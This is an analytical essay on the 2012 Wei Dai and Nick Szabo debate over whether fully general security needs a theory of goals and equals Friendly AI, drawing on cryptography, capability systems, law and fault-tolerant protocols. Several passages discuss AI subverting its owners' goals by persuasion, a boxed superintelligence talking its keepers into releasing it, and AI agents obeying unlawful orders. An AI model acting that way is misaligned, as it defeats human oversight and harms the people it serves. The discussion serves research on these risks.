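# Does fully general security require a theory of goals, and is it then the same problem as Friendly AI?

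## The 2012 exchange and what the claim says

Computer security is the study of how to protect computers, data and the people who depend on them from deliberate interference. AI alignment is the study of how to get an artificial intelligence to pursue what its designers or users intend. The two fields developed separately, but in July 2012 the cryptographer Wei Dai argued that, at their most ambitious, they address nearly the same problem. His short essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Dai, 2012), responded to another cryptographer, Nick Szabo, who thought that security questions were the only useful ones to ask about intelligent machines.

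Szabo and Dai both studied computer science at the University of Washington and cared about economics. In 1998, a decade before Bitcoin, Szabo designed a form of digital money called "bit gold" and Dai designed another called "b-money". Szabo also trained as a lawyer, and much of his work is an attempt to turn legal arrangements into technology. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1994) defined a smart contract as a computerised protocol that carries out a contract's terms with as little need as possible for trusted intermediaries. In *Proplets*, he later sketched devices that would build property, contract and tort law into technology "at a very basic level", without relying on central planning or AI.

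Dai came to cryptography partly through science fiction. He began work on Crypto++, a free library of encryption routines, shortly after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose villain is a superhuman power called the Blight. He hoped better security would help people hold out against something like it. Vinge also popularized the idea of a technological Singularity, and in notes for a talk to librarians he thought it plausible that people would fairly soon create, or become, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative way (Vinge, 2011).

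Szabo was dismissive of the idea. In an essay that LessWrong readers discussed under the title *Beware Pascal's Scams*, he warned against movements that ask people to worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous stakes, when the low probability reflects poor evidence rather than known odds. He confirmed that he meant believers in the Singularity. He pictured a future economy of highly specialised machines, with people living off their ownership of them. That arrangement lasts only as long as owners keep control of what they own, which led Szabo to the subject of security.

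Dai was answering a comment that Szabo wrote on his blog, Unenumerated. In it, Szabo said that talk of the "goals" of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) was anthropomorphic, infeasible, irrelevant or hopelessly vague. His model of a good question came from symmetric-key cryptography, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. According to Szabo, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no computer can break a cipher built on them, however intelligent it is and whatever its goals. If engineers could make protection against malicious software equally strong, nobody would need to ask about the software's goals. Szabo considered such security questions the real issues, above all the security of property rights, and called the rest "BS".

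Dai had once held much the same view and gave two reasons for dropping it. The first was that the economics of security favour the attacker everywhere except in cryptography. The second is the claim this report examines: "Solving the problem of security at a sufficient level of generality requires understanding goals". Dai added that it is "essentially equivalent to solving Friendliness", the problem of building an AI that wants what is good for us. He supported this with two imagined cases. In one, a hostile AI gets the owner of an impregnable fortress to give up their own goals by presenting a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely convincing. In the other, the AI does the same to the owner's robot servant, which still thinks it serves the owner. Dai asked how anyone could say whether a person or a machine is "secure" or "subverted" without mentioning goals.

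Szabo replied in four brief points, none of which addressed the fortress or the servant. He now ranked computer security and law as the two most important subjects for anyone worried about the alleged threat. He stood by his complaint that "AGI" and "friendliness" were hopelessly vague, anthropomorphic or infeasible. He accepted the term "goals" in computing only for actual algorithms or clearly defined classes of them. The closest equivalent he could find was the postcondition, a condition that must hold when a program finishes. After a sorting program has run, for example, the list must be in order. He imagined a world in which software ignores the output of any program that has violated a postcondition.

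Dai disputed the charge of vagueness. He argued that having several competing definitions, some of which may turn out wrong, is different from being hopelessly vague, and that cryptographers had lived with competing definitions of "secure" for decades. He asked why "AGI goals" was hopelessly vague when "cryptographic security" in 1980 was not. By then much of the discussion had turned to how many highly intelligent lawyers there have ever been, and Szabo had said he was leaving because people were reading him carelessly. When Dai listed the questions still open between them, Szabo answered briefly. He thought the evidence could not distinguish the probability that AGI would arrive before specialised programs had filled its economic niches from an arbitrarily low one. He said that putting a probability on malware protection as strong as cryptography would be false precision, but that it was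 at least a clearly stated aim. In his view, whether a goal is vague depends on how formally it is stated and whether there is an accurate way to measure progress towards it. Dai replied that he had wanted responses to his arguments, not just to the questions.

He used the two cases again in August 2024, when he quoted them in the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a proposal to make AI systems and the institutions around them safe by mathematical proof. He doubted that anyone could yet formalise what a good social system is, given how little philosophers have settled about human values. Steve Omohundro, defending the proposal, agreed that those questions would need answers in the longer run, but thought the urgent task was to build infrastructure provably robust against defined classes of attack. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai (2025) also links to the 2012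 essay in a list of the problems in AI risk that he has tried to make clear to others.

### The terms, in one house

The owner of a house with a lock on the front door is the *protected party*, the one whose interests the defence exists to preserve. A burglar is an *adversary*, an agent acting against the protected party. We can describe the burglar by what he can do (he can pick ordinary locks but cannot cut steel) and sometimes also by what he wants (he wants jewellery and does not want a fight). A lock that withstands hand tools for ten minutes gives *worst-case security*, because within those limits it keeps out every adversary, whatever they want. An owner who keeps nothing worth stealing has *incentive-based security*, which deters thieves but not arsonists.

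A house is secure or insecure only relative to a *security policy*, a statement of which events count as a breach. If a neighbour uses a spare key to water the plants and a former lodger uses a copied key to read the post, the lock turns the same way for both, and only the policy distinguishes them. Szabo had already used a similar idea in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001), where he listed the practical problems of business relationships, such as privacy and protecting property, and defined a security hole as any weakness that raises the risk of "violating these goals". So his objection in 2012 was to speculation about what an imagined machine would want, not to the word "goals" itself.

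A *goal* here is what an agent chooses its actions to bring about, whether or not it is written down anywhere in the agent. Dai offered a similar test during the exchange, by which an AI has real-world goals if it generally succeeds in modeling its environment and chooses actions by their predicted effects on that environment. Earlier in the discussion, a commenter had proposed the utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome, as a model of machine goals that is not vague. Another commenter found it somewhat vague because it does not specify whether the machine values the state of the world, its own model of the world, or the signals from its sensors.

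A robot housekeeper has *alignment* if it pursues what the owner intends, such as keeping the door locked and letting the neighbour in. *Friendliness* is a much stronger property. An AI has it if its goals, pursued with great capability, lead to outcomes good for humans. The term is the older name for the most ambitious form of alignment. A housekeeper that hides its owner's stolen goods has alignment without Friendliness. So does one that does the chores well but has an idea of a tidy world that nobody would want carried out with unlimited power.

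Friendliness and security also differ in whether they assume an adversary. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on reasoning about machines that may be smarter than their makers, says that people in computer security assume an intelligent adversary looking for flaws. An AI should not be an adversary if its makers have built it correctly. Arbital calls that a large "if" and recommends similar scrutiny while the makers are still trying to do so.

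### Whose goals?

The sentence "security requires understanding goals" changes its meaning with the owner of the goals.

The goals in question might be the attacker's. Szabo's cipher is the clearest case of a defense that doesn't require knowing them, since its strength, if it has any, is the same against a spy, a thief and a bored student. Deterrence does depend on the attacker's goals, because a penalty works only on people who want to avoid it.

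The goals might be the protected party's. Somebody has to decide that the neighbour is welcome and the lodger is not, and the natural person to ask is the owner. This becomes a problem when the attack is on the owner's judgement. Suppose a confidence trickster persuades the owner to sign over the deeds. No lock has failed, and the owner may be delighted with the deal. Dai's fortress is an extreme version of this, because its owner ends up with different goals and not merely a bad deal. One commenter on Dai's essay thought that the force of the example depends on how a person regards value drift, the change in what someone values over time. People who want to get whatever they value at each moment can concentrate on security "without reference to goals", but those who rank their present values above their later ones, and believe that their values can change, also have their present values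 to protect.

The goals in question might also be those of the protected party's own machines. A robot housekeeper might start leaving the side door unlatched on Thursdays, when a burglar finds it convenient, while believing that it is still doing its job. Dai's robot servant is in this position. Calling the servant *subverted* means that someone has made it serve another's ends, possibly without its noticing, and that seems to be a claim about what it now pursues and for whom.

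Both of Dai's cases concern the goals of the people and machines on the defending side. The outside AI is hostile by stipulation, and what it hopes to gain does not affect either case. Without these examples, the claim sounds as if it is about attackers, and people often repeat it that way. Szabo's remark encourages the confusion because he set aside the goals of the attacking software. Dai and Szabo need not disagree that those goals can be set aside. A cipher could hold against every eavesdropper, whatever the motive, and still fail to protect a key-holder who is talked into handing over the key. Szabo's worry that owners might lose control of their machines is closer to Dai's servant case than to the cipher example.

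### What "equivalent" would take

In mathematics and computer science, one problem *reduces* to another if a solution to the second would yield a solution to the first. Suppose a calculator can add, subtract, halve and square, but has no key for multiplication. Its user can still multiply, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2.

For 7 and 5 this gives (144 − 49 − 25) / 2, which is 35. Multiplication therefore reduces to squaring, given the other keys. Squaring also reduces to multiplication, since a square is a number times itself. Because each reduces to the other, the two problems are *equivalent*. Often there is an obvious reduction in only one direction. For example, anyone who can split a number into its prime factors can tell whether it is prime, but learning that a number is not prime does not by itself reveal its factors.

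Showing that general security and Friendliness are equivalent therefore requires two arguments. The first must show that solving Friendliness would also solve general security, presumably because a Friendly AI could do the guarding. Dai hinted at this when he described Friendly AI as an "offensive" approach to security, one that takes over the world instead of defending part of it. The second must show that solving general security would also solve Friendliness. It isn't enough to show that a guard must know what the owner values. A method for keeping a servant loyal assumes that the servant is already loyal, so the argument must also explain how to get a loyal servant in the first place.

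Dai did not present either argument as a formal reduction, which would have required exact statements of both problems. Neither problem had one in 2012. He also hedged, writing "essentially equivalent" in the claim and concluding only that fully solving security is "not very different" from solving Friendliness. He limited the claim to security at "a sufficient level of generality", meaning protection against every route by which a person might lose what they have, including persuasion.

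The claim that security needs *some reference* to goals is much weaker than the claim that security and Friendly AI are the same problem. A card on the door reading "no entry without my permission" refers to the owner's wishes, but its writer needed no theory of what wishes are. A stronger claim is that security needs a *theory* of goals, one that could establish what any person's or machine's goals are and whether somebody has tampered with them. Even that would not make the two problems equivalent, just as locksmithing requires some knowledge of metallurgy but is a different trade.

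A commenter on Dai's essay raised nearly this objection at the time. The commenter suspected that the essay followed a common pattern of argument, in which understanding one thing requires understanding whatever it interacts with, another subject describes many of those things, and so studying that subject is the best way to learn about the original thing. The commenter asked whether that was a fair description, and which of the two subjects Dai expected to advance the other. If the problems were strictly equivalent, a complete solution to either would completely solve both, so equivalence alone would give no reason to prefer work on Friendliness to work on security. Dai would need a further reason for that preference, such as his view that defenders outside cryptography are losing.

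## The case that security needs no theory of goals

Szabo made his case in a blog comment, and his only worked example was a cipher. By 2012 cryptographers had spent three decades making the idea behind that example precise, and their work makes his position much stronger. A designer who can defend against every attacker at once doesn't need to know what any particular attacker wants.

### A game without motives

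A symmetric-key cipher is meant to produce messages that an eavesdropper cannot read. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* makes this precise with a template, under which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Anyone defining security must therefore specify what attackers can do and what would count as a successful attack.

For the simplest kind of encryption, the break in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* is winning a guessing game.

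1. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, say "sell" and "hold".
2. A referee generates a random key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and hands over the result.
3. The adversary guesses which message the referee encrypted.

A blind guess wins half the time. The scheme is secure if every adversary within the computing bound wins with probability

Pr[win] ≤ 1/2 + negl(n).

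Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and negl(n) is a "negligible" function, such as 2⁻ⁿ, that eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows. The computing bound allows any algorithm, including one that tosses coins, whose number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Designers need both the computing bound and the negligible term if a short key is to protect long messages, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key, and even one with almost no time could guess a key and occasionally be right.

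Letting the adversary choose the messages is reasonable because real eavesdroppers often know a lot already. If a rival knows that a broker's note reads either "sell" or "hold", a cipher that leaks the one bit distinguishing them is useless to the broker, however well it hides everything else.

The definition doesn't mention why an attacker would want to win. This follows what Katz and Lindell call the "arbitrary adversary principle", which lets designers make assumptions about an attacker's abilities but not about how the attacker will use them, because nobody can foresee every strategy. A motive matters only by leading an attacker to run one algorithm instead of another, and the definition already covers every algorithm within the bound.

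*Notes for Lecture 2* (Trevisan, 2009) gives an equivalent definition, semantic security, in which the attacker's goal appears as a variable. Eve, the eavesdropper, wants to learn some fact f(M) about a message M. f(M) might be the whole message, or only whether it contains the words "I hate Eve". The cipher is semantically secure if, for every f and whatever Eve already knows about M, intercepting the encrypted message barely improves her chance of finding f(M).

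A short proof shows that a cipher meets this standard if nobody can win the guessing game. Suppose Eve has a procedure for working out f(M) from the intercepted text. Without tapping the line, she could run the same procedure on a row of zeros encrypted under a key of her own. If the procedure did noticeably worse on the zeros, Eve could use it to tell an encryption of M from an encryption of zeros, and so win the game. By assumption she cannot win, so the procedure must do about as well on the zeros. Since the zeros contain no information about M, Eve gains almost nothing by tapping the line.

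For a cipher that meets the definition, then, Szabo's remark that an attacker's goals do not matter is a theorem. The definition includes a goal f, but it must hold for every f, so the designer never has to find out which one an attacker has.

### What the computing bound buys

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average it would find the right key in half that time, which is still far too long for an attack to be practical.

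This protection depends entirely on the length of the key. DES, an older American encryption standard, had 56-bit keys, and the same machine would try every possible key in less than a tenth of a second. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman pointed out in 1977 that 56 bits were too few, according to the course notes in MIT's *What is Security?* (2023). MIT later had to move its login system to ciphers with longer keys.

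Each extra bit doubles the attacker's search and adds very little work for honest users. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives an example of an invented scheme in which the defence benefits when everybody's computers become four times faster. The honest users double the security parameter and still finish in 3.2 seconds. The attacker, who used to need three weeks for a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of success, now needs more than 13 weeks for a one in 2⁸⁰ chance. Szabo hoped to reproduce this feature of cryptography elsewhere, and Dai also considered cryptography the one field where the economics do not favour attackers.

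Quantum computers change the calculation but not the conclusion. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches N possibilities in about √N steps, which reduces 2¹²⁸ guesses to about 2⁶⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that would take less than 20 seconds. But the steps have to run one after another, and quantum operations are slow. At a million steps a second, a single machine would need more than half a million years. Sharing the work among a hundred machines makes the search only ten times faster, because the speedup grows with the square root of the number of machines. Grover's method is also essentially the best possible for a search with no structure to exploit. Doubling the key to 256 bits restores the old margin, since the square root of 2²⁵⁶ is 2¹²⁸.

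### Where Szabo's wording goes too far

Szabo's guarantee that "no computational entity, classical or quantum" can crack symmetric ciphers depends on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always quickly find one. Szabo acknowledges this condition with an "if", but even if one-way functions exist, the ciphers people use might not be secure. The theorem establishes only that a cryptographer can build *some* secure cipher from any one-way function. The security of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, rests on a separate conjecture that no attack on it is much better than trying the keys. A function can also be one-way for ordinary computers but not for quantum ones. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example, because Peter Shor's quantum algorithm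 of 1994 would factor the product quickly.

"No computational entity" is also too strong, because an entity with unlimited time can try every key. The one-time pad withstands even this attack, but it needs a fresh key as long as all the messages combined.

Szabo's condition for public-key cryptography, in which strangers can communicate without first sharing a secret, was that "NP-hard" schemes exist. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Deployed schemes rest on factoring, discrete logarithms and, more recently, problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and nobody has shown that these are NP-hard in the form the schemes use. NP-hardness would not be enough in any case, because it concerns a problem's hardest instances, and a cipher needs the random instances that its key generator produces to be hard.

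Conversely, a proof that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice, as the former government cryptographer Nicky Mouha explains in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The proof might not provide a method fast enough to use.

With those repairs, Szabo's claim is that a well-studied conjecture protects a cipher's users against anyone whose computing power is below some bound. AI systems have begun to test such conjectures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on a weakened form of AES and on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model needed 60 hours to find the attack on HAWK, which experts had studied for two years, according to The Decoder's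 *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The AES attack was 200 to 800 times better than earlier ones, but it applies to a version with only seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. It also needs an impractical number of messages chosen by the attacker, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. Neither attack affects systems in use.

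The hard problem that a cryptographic scheme relies on is often sounder than the scheme itself. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to search for flaws and found eight published constructions that fail at their stated settings or claims. One was a digital version of a sealed envelope that could be opened to show any message. Each failure lay one level above the assumption that supports the scheme. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that by December the US National Security Agency had urged immediate upgrades after AI companies privately disclosed unknown weaknesses, although government agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate, widespread threat.

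Szabo said that neither the attacker's intelligence nor its goals would matter. This evidence counts against the first claim, because intelligence matters a great deal for finding out that a conjecture is false. The attacker's goals still play no part, since a working attack on HAWK would serve a spy and a prankster equally well.

### From ciphers to programs

Szabo hoped that engineers could do for software what cryptographers had done for messages. He linked to Polaris, a system that Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) built for Windows XP at Hewlett-Packard and described in an article of the same name. Ordinary operating systems let every program do anything that the logged-in user may do. A game of solitaire, for example, is allowed to search the user's files for secrets and send them to a competitor. A virus therefore doesn't need to exploit a programming error, because the system has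 already given it all the permissions it needs.

The remedy is to give each program only the authority its job requires. In an object-capability system, a program can act on an object, such as a file, only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies the object and grants the right to use it. Whatever a program is trying to achieve, it cannot open the tax returns unless it has been given a reference to them, even if the user running it has permission to open them.

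Polaris approximated this with existing Windows tools. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file to a folder belonging to a restricted account, started Excel inside that account, and kept the copy and the original synchronized. If the user then chose another file from the menu, a trusted component passed only that file to Excel. The user didn't have to answer security questions, because clicking on a file already gave permission. A virus inside the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but very little else.

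About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and some outsiders used the first version from 2005. Several ran into viruses, which did no damage outside the restricted accounts. The next version still placed no limit on network access, so a virus could send the open document to a competitor. Dai thought Polaris was odd to cite in 2012, when malicious software easily compromised much newer operating systems. That is a fair point about how few machines ran anything like Polaris, but it does not show that the principle fails where people apply it.

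The principle does have a limit that ciphers lack. A program needs some authority to be of any use, and its goals can matter within that authority. Accounting software that may edit the accounts can falsify them. (An honest program can also misuse its authority because somebody has tricked it, a problem that now affects AI assistants.)

Szabo proposed that software ignore the output of any program that violates a postcondition, and this helps with the remaining authority. A sorting program's postcondition must require that the output be in the correct order and contain the same items as the input, since a program could otherwise pass by returning an empty list. For a list of numbers, only one output meets both requirements, so a hostile program that passes the check has returned exactly what a loyal one would have. Anyone who uses only the output doesn't need to know which kind of program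 produced it. Capabilities can stop the program from doing anything else.

Most tasks have more acceptable answers than sorting does. Suppose a route planner must return a route within five per cent of the shortest. Dozens of routes may qualify, and a planner built to favour an advertiser could choose the one past the advertiser's billboards every time and still meet the condition. The user could add a condition about billboards, but only after noticing them and deciding that they mattered. Verified software also depends on the choice of condition, even though engineers prove in advance that the condition will always hold.

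### Defence without a central plan

Mark Miller, one of the designers of Polaris, later helped extend this approach from single computers to whole societies. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017 or later), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann oppose the plan of building one superintelligent machine and giving it the right goals. They argue that this plan makes human safety depend on first settling philosophical questions that people have disputed for thousands of years.

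Their alternative starts from the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence with no goal of its own. People, companies and programs make requests of one another. They mostly agree to exchanges they expect to benefit from, so civilisation tends, imperfectly, to serve the people in it, although nobody has written down what is good for everyone. Peterson and colleagues want large numbers of AI systems to join this network, working for different owners and checking each other, with none able to dominate. They compare the task to drafting the US Constitution, whose framers aimed to prevent tyranny rather than specify the best possible society.

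All of this requires computers that attackers cannot take over. Peterson and colleagues believe that most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities, have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. They see the obstacle as a multi-trillion-dollar stock of software built on foundations that nobody can secure, and they hope to grow secure systems alongside it until people can switch. Like Szabo, they hold that formal security does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, so a system that is really secure before AGI arrives should remain secure afterwards. They admit that such guarantees hold only if the hardware works as specified, and that a manufacturer could build in a trap door.

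The paper also considers a scenario related to Dai's fortress. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence confined to a secure computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might persuade its keepers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues cannot exclude this, but they find such gullibility implausible and suggest experiments to measure it. Their programme depends heavily on that judgement, because it relies on people's consent to show what is good for them, and someone who has fallen for a false but irresistible argument also consents.

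In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of a book written with Miller and Peterson, Duettmann (2024) gives a further reason for building on consent. Some future participants will have artificial minds, and what they want may be very alien to humans. A system of voluntary exchange can include them without anyone first working out their values, if its computers are secure "at every level", from the hardware to the user interface. The programme still depends partly on what agents want, because the 2017-era paper lists rewards for cooperation among its techniques, and a reward works only on an agent that wants it.

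### Who decides what counts as winning

A security definition must specify both the adversary and what counts as a break, and "every adversary" supplies only the first. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to supply the second for encryption, and the answers tend to come in the same order. Students first propose that no adversary should be able to find the key, but a cipher that ignored its key and sent the message in plain text would meet this definition. Next they propose that no adversary should be able to recover the whole message, which would allow a cipher to reveal 90 per cent of an employment contract, including the salary. If the rule is that no adversary may learn any single character, the cipher could still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. Forbidding the leak of "meaningful" information comes closer, but what is meaningful varies from one user to the next. The accepted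 answer is that the adversary must not be able to compute any function of the message.

That answer avoids the question of what the owner cares about by protecting everything. It is the best reply to somebody who thinks that security must involve the owner's goals, and it very nearly works for secrecy, except that common ciphers reveal how long a message is. Length can be enough to distinguish "yes" from "no" or a five-figure salary from a six-figure one. Hiding it means padding every message to a standard size, which adds data to send or store, so *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* advises users to decide whether the leak matters in their case. When complete protection has drawbacks, the designer has to ask what the owner minds losing.

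Outside cryptography the drawback is usually much greater, because a system that forbade everything would be useless. MIT's course notes describe an airline that let business-class passengers change their tickets at any time without a fee. One customer took a flight and then changed the ticket, and could keep flying indefinitely for the price of one journey. The software had no bug, but the airline had never stated that it wanted payment for each flight. According to the notes, a security goal cannot be "wrong" in the way that a program can, but it may turn out not to be what the people who set it needed.

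A security definition can also fail because it omits an ability that attackers have in practice. Katz and Lindell describe ciphers with sound security proofs that engineers put on smart cards. Attackers worked out the keys by measuring the cards' fluctuating power consumption, an ability the definition did not include.

Dai used failures like these against Szabo in 2012. In the discussion of *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he wrote that even after decades of research by hundreds of cryptologists, a scheme could satisfy a formal definition of security and still let attackers steal information in ways its designer had not anticipated. He was answering Szabo's charge of vagueness, but the observation also partly supports his larger claim, because what counts as a break in a security definition always reflects something the protected party cares about.

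It need not encode very much, though. The airline was missing one clause, and supplying it required no theory of what airlines want. A single counterexample refuted each of the students' first three definitions, and anyone could recognise the failure without asking why an employee would want a salary kept private. This way of correcting definitions works as long as the owner can look at the result and object to it. In Dai's fortress, the false argument has convinced the owner, who would see nothing to object to.

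## Law and deterrence: does defence depend on what the attacker wants?

Most property is far less well protected than an encrypted message. Anyone with a brick can get through a shop window, and shopkeepers rely on few people wanting the goods badly enough to risk arrest. Law was the other half of Szabo's answer to Dai. In the discussion of *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he said that millions of people at least as clever as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher who coined the term "Friendly AI", had developed law over more than a thousand years. He argued that law deals every day with real agents who hold very different values, and that nobody could compete with it by inventing a philosophy from scratch.

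Some commenters thought "millions" was too high, but they agreed that English common law is effective and that clever people have put a great deal of work into it. One of them suggested that Szabo's point about AI might be that legal incentives align people's interests with the social good so well that the same incentives would work on new kinds of beings "without much dependence on their decisionmaking processes". Defenders would then need good laws, but would not need to address the machines' goals.

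### Choosing a country to retire in

The economist Robin Hanson had made a fuller case for this view in 2009. He had asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like in future, and most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easily killed. At a workshop the same week, two dozen experts mostly agreed that what mattered was giving robots the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something.

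Hanson thought people should judge robots as they would judge a new country if they had to leave their own. They would probably look for one that had a use for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They probably wouldn't look for sickly inhabitants or choose by a survey of values. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, humans should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make productive partners. Later, when humans have few skills left to sell, they will be like people choosing a country to retire in, and will mainly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, human savings could buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

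Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that humans could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful AI that was merely neutral about their existence. Hanson compared this with the fear of foreigners. People evolved to fear strangers, but they have since developed trade, contracts and treaties, which require others to be predictable and to speak a translatable language, but not to share their values. Richer newcomers might outbid one's descendants for scarce goods such as houses with a sea view, though that problem is worst when the newcomers have the same tastes. Hanson admitted that war and theft remain a danger, but he thought that people had made both much rarer by learning to make commitments and monitor one another, and that empathy had contributed little.

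When readers objected, he clarified that robots' values do matter. He complained that people dwell on how different those values are instead of working on ways to keep the peace. He recommended that humans and robots live among each other and use the same institutions, so that many alliances based on shared interests would include both.

Another blogger, who largely agreed with Hanson, added that outsiders can check rules more easily than values. Checking whether a company gives its employees proper toilet breaks is hard, but checking whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values is practically impossible. If a machine were cleverer than its inspectors, everyone except the programmer would have to take its values on trust. The blogger made an exception for an AI so powerful that only its programmer would have any say in what happened, because values might then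 matter most.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that genetically engineered humans might eventually surpass everyone else in intelligence, persuasion and the ability to deceive. Barnett expects that they would still mostly work within existing institutions and not try to overthrow the government. He expects the same of AIs, which could trade with humans for property and services.

These comparisons assume a lot about the newcomers. Engineered humans would have human parents and largely human motives. A retiree arrives in a country where the police already protect residents and deter thieves. Hanson's example of cars replacing horses is less comforting, since he notes that most horses could not earn enough to live on. Horses owned nothing, so his case for humans depends on secure property rights, which somebody has to enforce against the robots.

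### Who enforces the law

A lawyer in the 2012 thread thought Szabo misunderstood law. The lawyer described law as a society's rules about how and when to use coercive violence, and said that those who carry it out, such as police officers, may care little about the abstract questions that matter for AI. Law also has "backdoors", namely legislators. The US Congress can override almost any rule made by judges by passing a statute, however many centuries of thought went into the rule. An attacker who can influence the legislature therefore does not have to break the law.

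The commenter who had tried to restate Szabo's view also doubted it. The legal system depends on the loyalty of the security forces and on citizens who broadly agree about right and wrong. Financial regulators keep changing their rules to catch new schemes that endanger the system or exploit government guarantees, yet financiers frequently outmanoeuvre them. Above all, the weak are easier to restrain than the strong, and courts mostly deal with people much weaker than the state. The commenter suggested civilian control of the armed forces as a better comparison for powerful AI. Coups have become rarer in developed countries, but the commenter attributed this more to changes in ideology and technology than to law. The commenter thought that if laws did turn out to be easy to enforce on AI, the situation would be fairly tractable even for superhuman machines with alien and inhumane aims.

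Szabo's reply addressed only the number of lawyers, not enforcement. Salib and Goldstein (2026) partly answer the enforcement question in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They respond to the view that law merely reflects the balance of power by arguing that law coordinates millions of people who cannot otherwise know what the others will do. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law, even if they think doing so would keep the peace. Police and company managers also go by the rules in force. Enforcement can therefore survive even though few officers care about legal theory, because each expects the others to go along with the law.

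That answer assumes the officers are human. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that government AI agents may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders, unless designers build them to refuse. A state that automates its police and civil service would then rely on its machines' goals instead of its staff's loyalty.

The problem of the financiers bears more directly on attackers. *Just make a new rule* contrasts traffic laws with income tax. Traffic laws let drivers know when it is safe to enter the road, which most drivers want. Hardly anybody wants to have less money, so taxpayers put great ingenuity into finding a "nearest unblocked strategy", an arrangement that the rule doesn't cover but that is as close as possible to the forbidden one. A rule full of gaps can work well among people who don't want to evade it, so how tightly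 legislators must draft a rule depends on what the people subject to it want, unless the rule has no gaps. *Can we rely on law* finds that legal systems do limit loopholes, partly through more careful drafting and amendments that catch common workarounds, but that these methods are "leaky and slow", and likely to become more so if AI speeds up the legal system.

### Defences that ignore motives and defences that price them

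Computer scientists have built defences of both kinds for much the same job. Suppose several servers keep copies of a shared ledger and must agree on every entry, although some of them may crash, lie or give different answers to different servers. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this as a problem facing the generals of a Byzantine army, some of whom are traitors. A system that copes with it has Byzantine fault tolerance. On a network with unpredictable delays, n servers can withstand f faulty ones only if

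n ≥ 3f + 1.

A server cannot wait to hear from everyone, because f faulty servers might never answer, so it has to act after hearing from n − f servers. Any two groups of that size have at least n − 2f members in common. If all the common members were faulty, they could support one entry to the first group and a contradictory entry to the second. The overlap must therefore contain at least one honest server, which requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. With four servers, one of them faulty, any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and will not support both entries. With three servers, two groups of two may have only the faulty server in common.

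As with a cipher, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker's motive, but only if no more than f servers are faulty and the others follow the protocol. With four servers, three have to do so. The designers therefore need to know something about their own machines. An attacker who can bribe the servers' operators, or register a thousand new servers under false names, defeats the system without contradicting the theorem.

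Rational cryptography assumes that all participants are self-interested, rather than dividing them into loyal and faulty ones. For example, two heirs might each hold a share of the code to a safe, with neither share revealing anything by itself. Each heir wants the code and would most like to be the only one who has it. If they are supposed to exchange shares at the same moment, each does better by sending nothing. If the other heir sends, the one who stays silent is the only one to learn the code, and if the other also stays silent, sending would have gained nothing.

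Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague showed in 2004 that randomness can solve this problem. In one later version, a dealer hands out new shares in every round. The shares combine into the real code with probability β and otherwise into a recognisable fake, and the heirs cannot tell which until they combine them. If anyone fails to send a share, the exchange stops for good. Suppose that learning the code together is worth 6 to an heir, learning it alone is worth 10, and nobody learning it is worth 0. An heir who stays silent gets 10β on average and one who cooperates gets 6, so the heirs cooperate as long as β is below 0.6. But an heir who wants the safe to stay shut can end the exchange in the first round by sending nothing, whatever the value of β.

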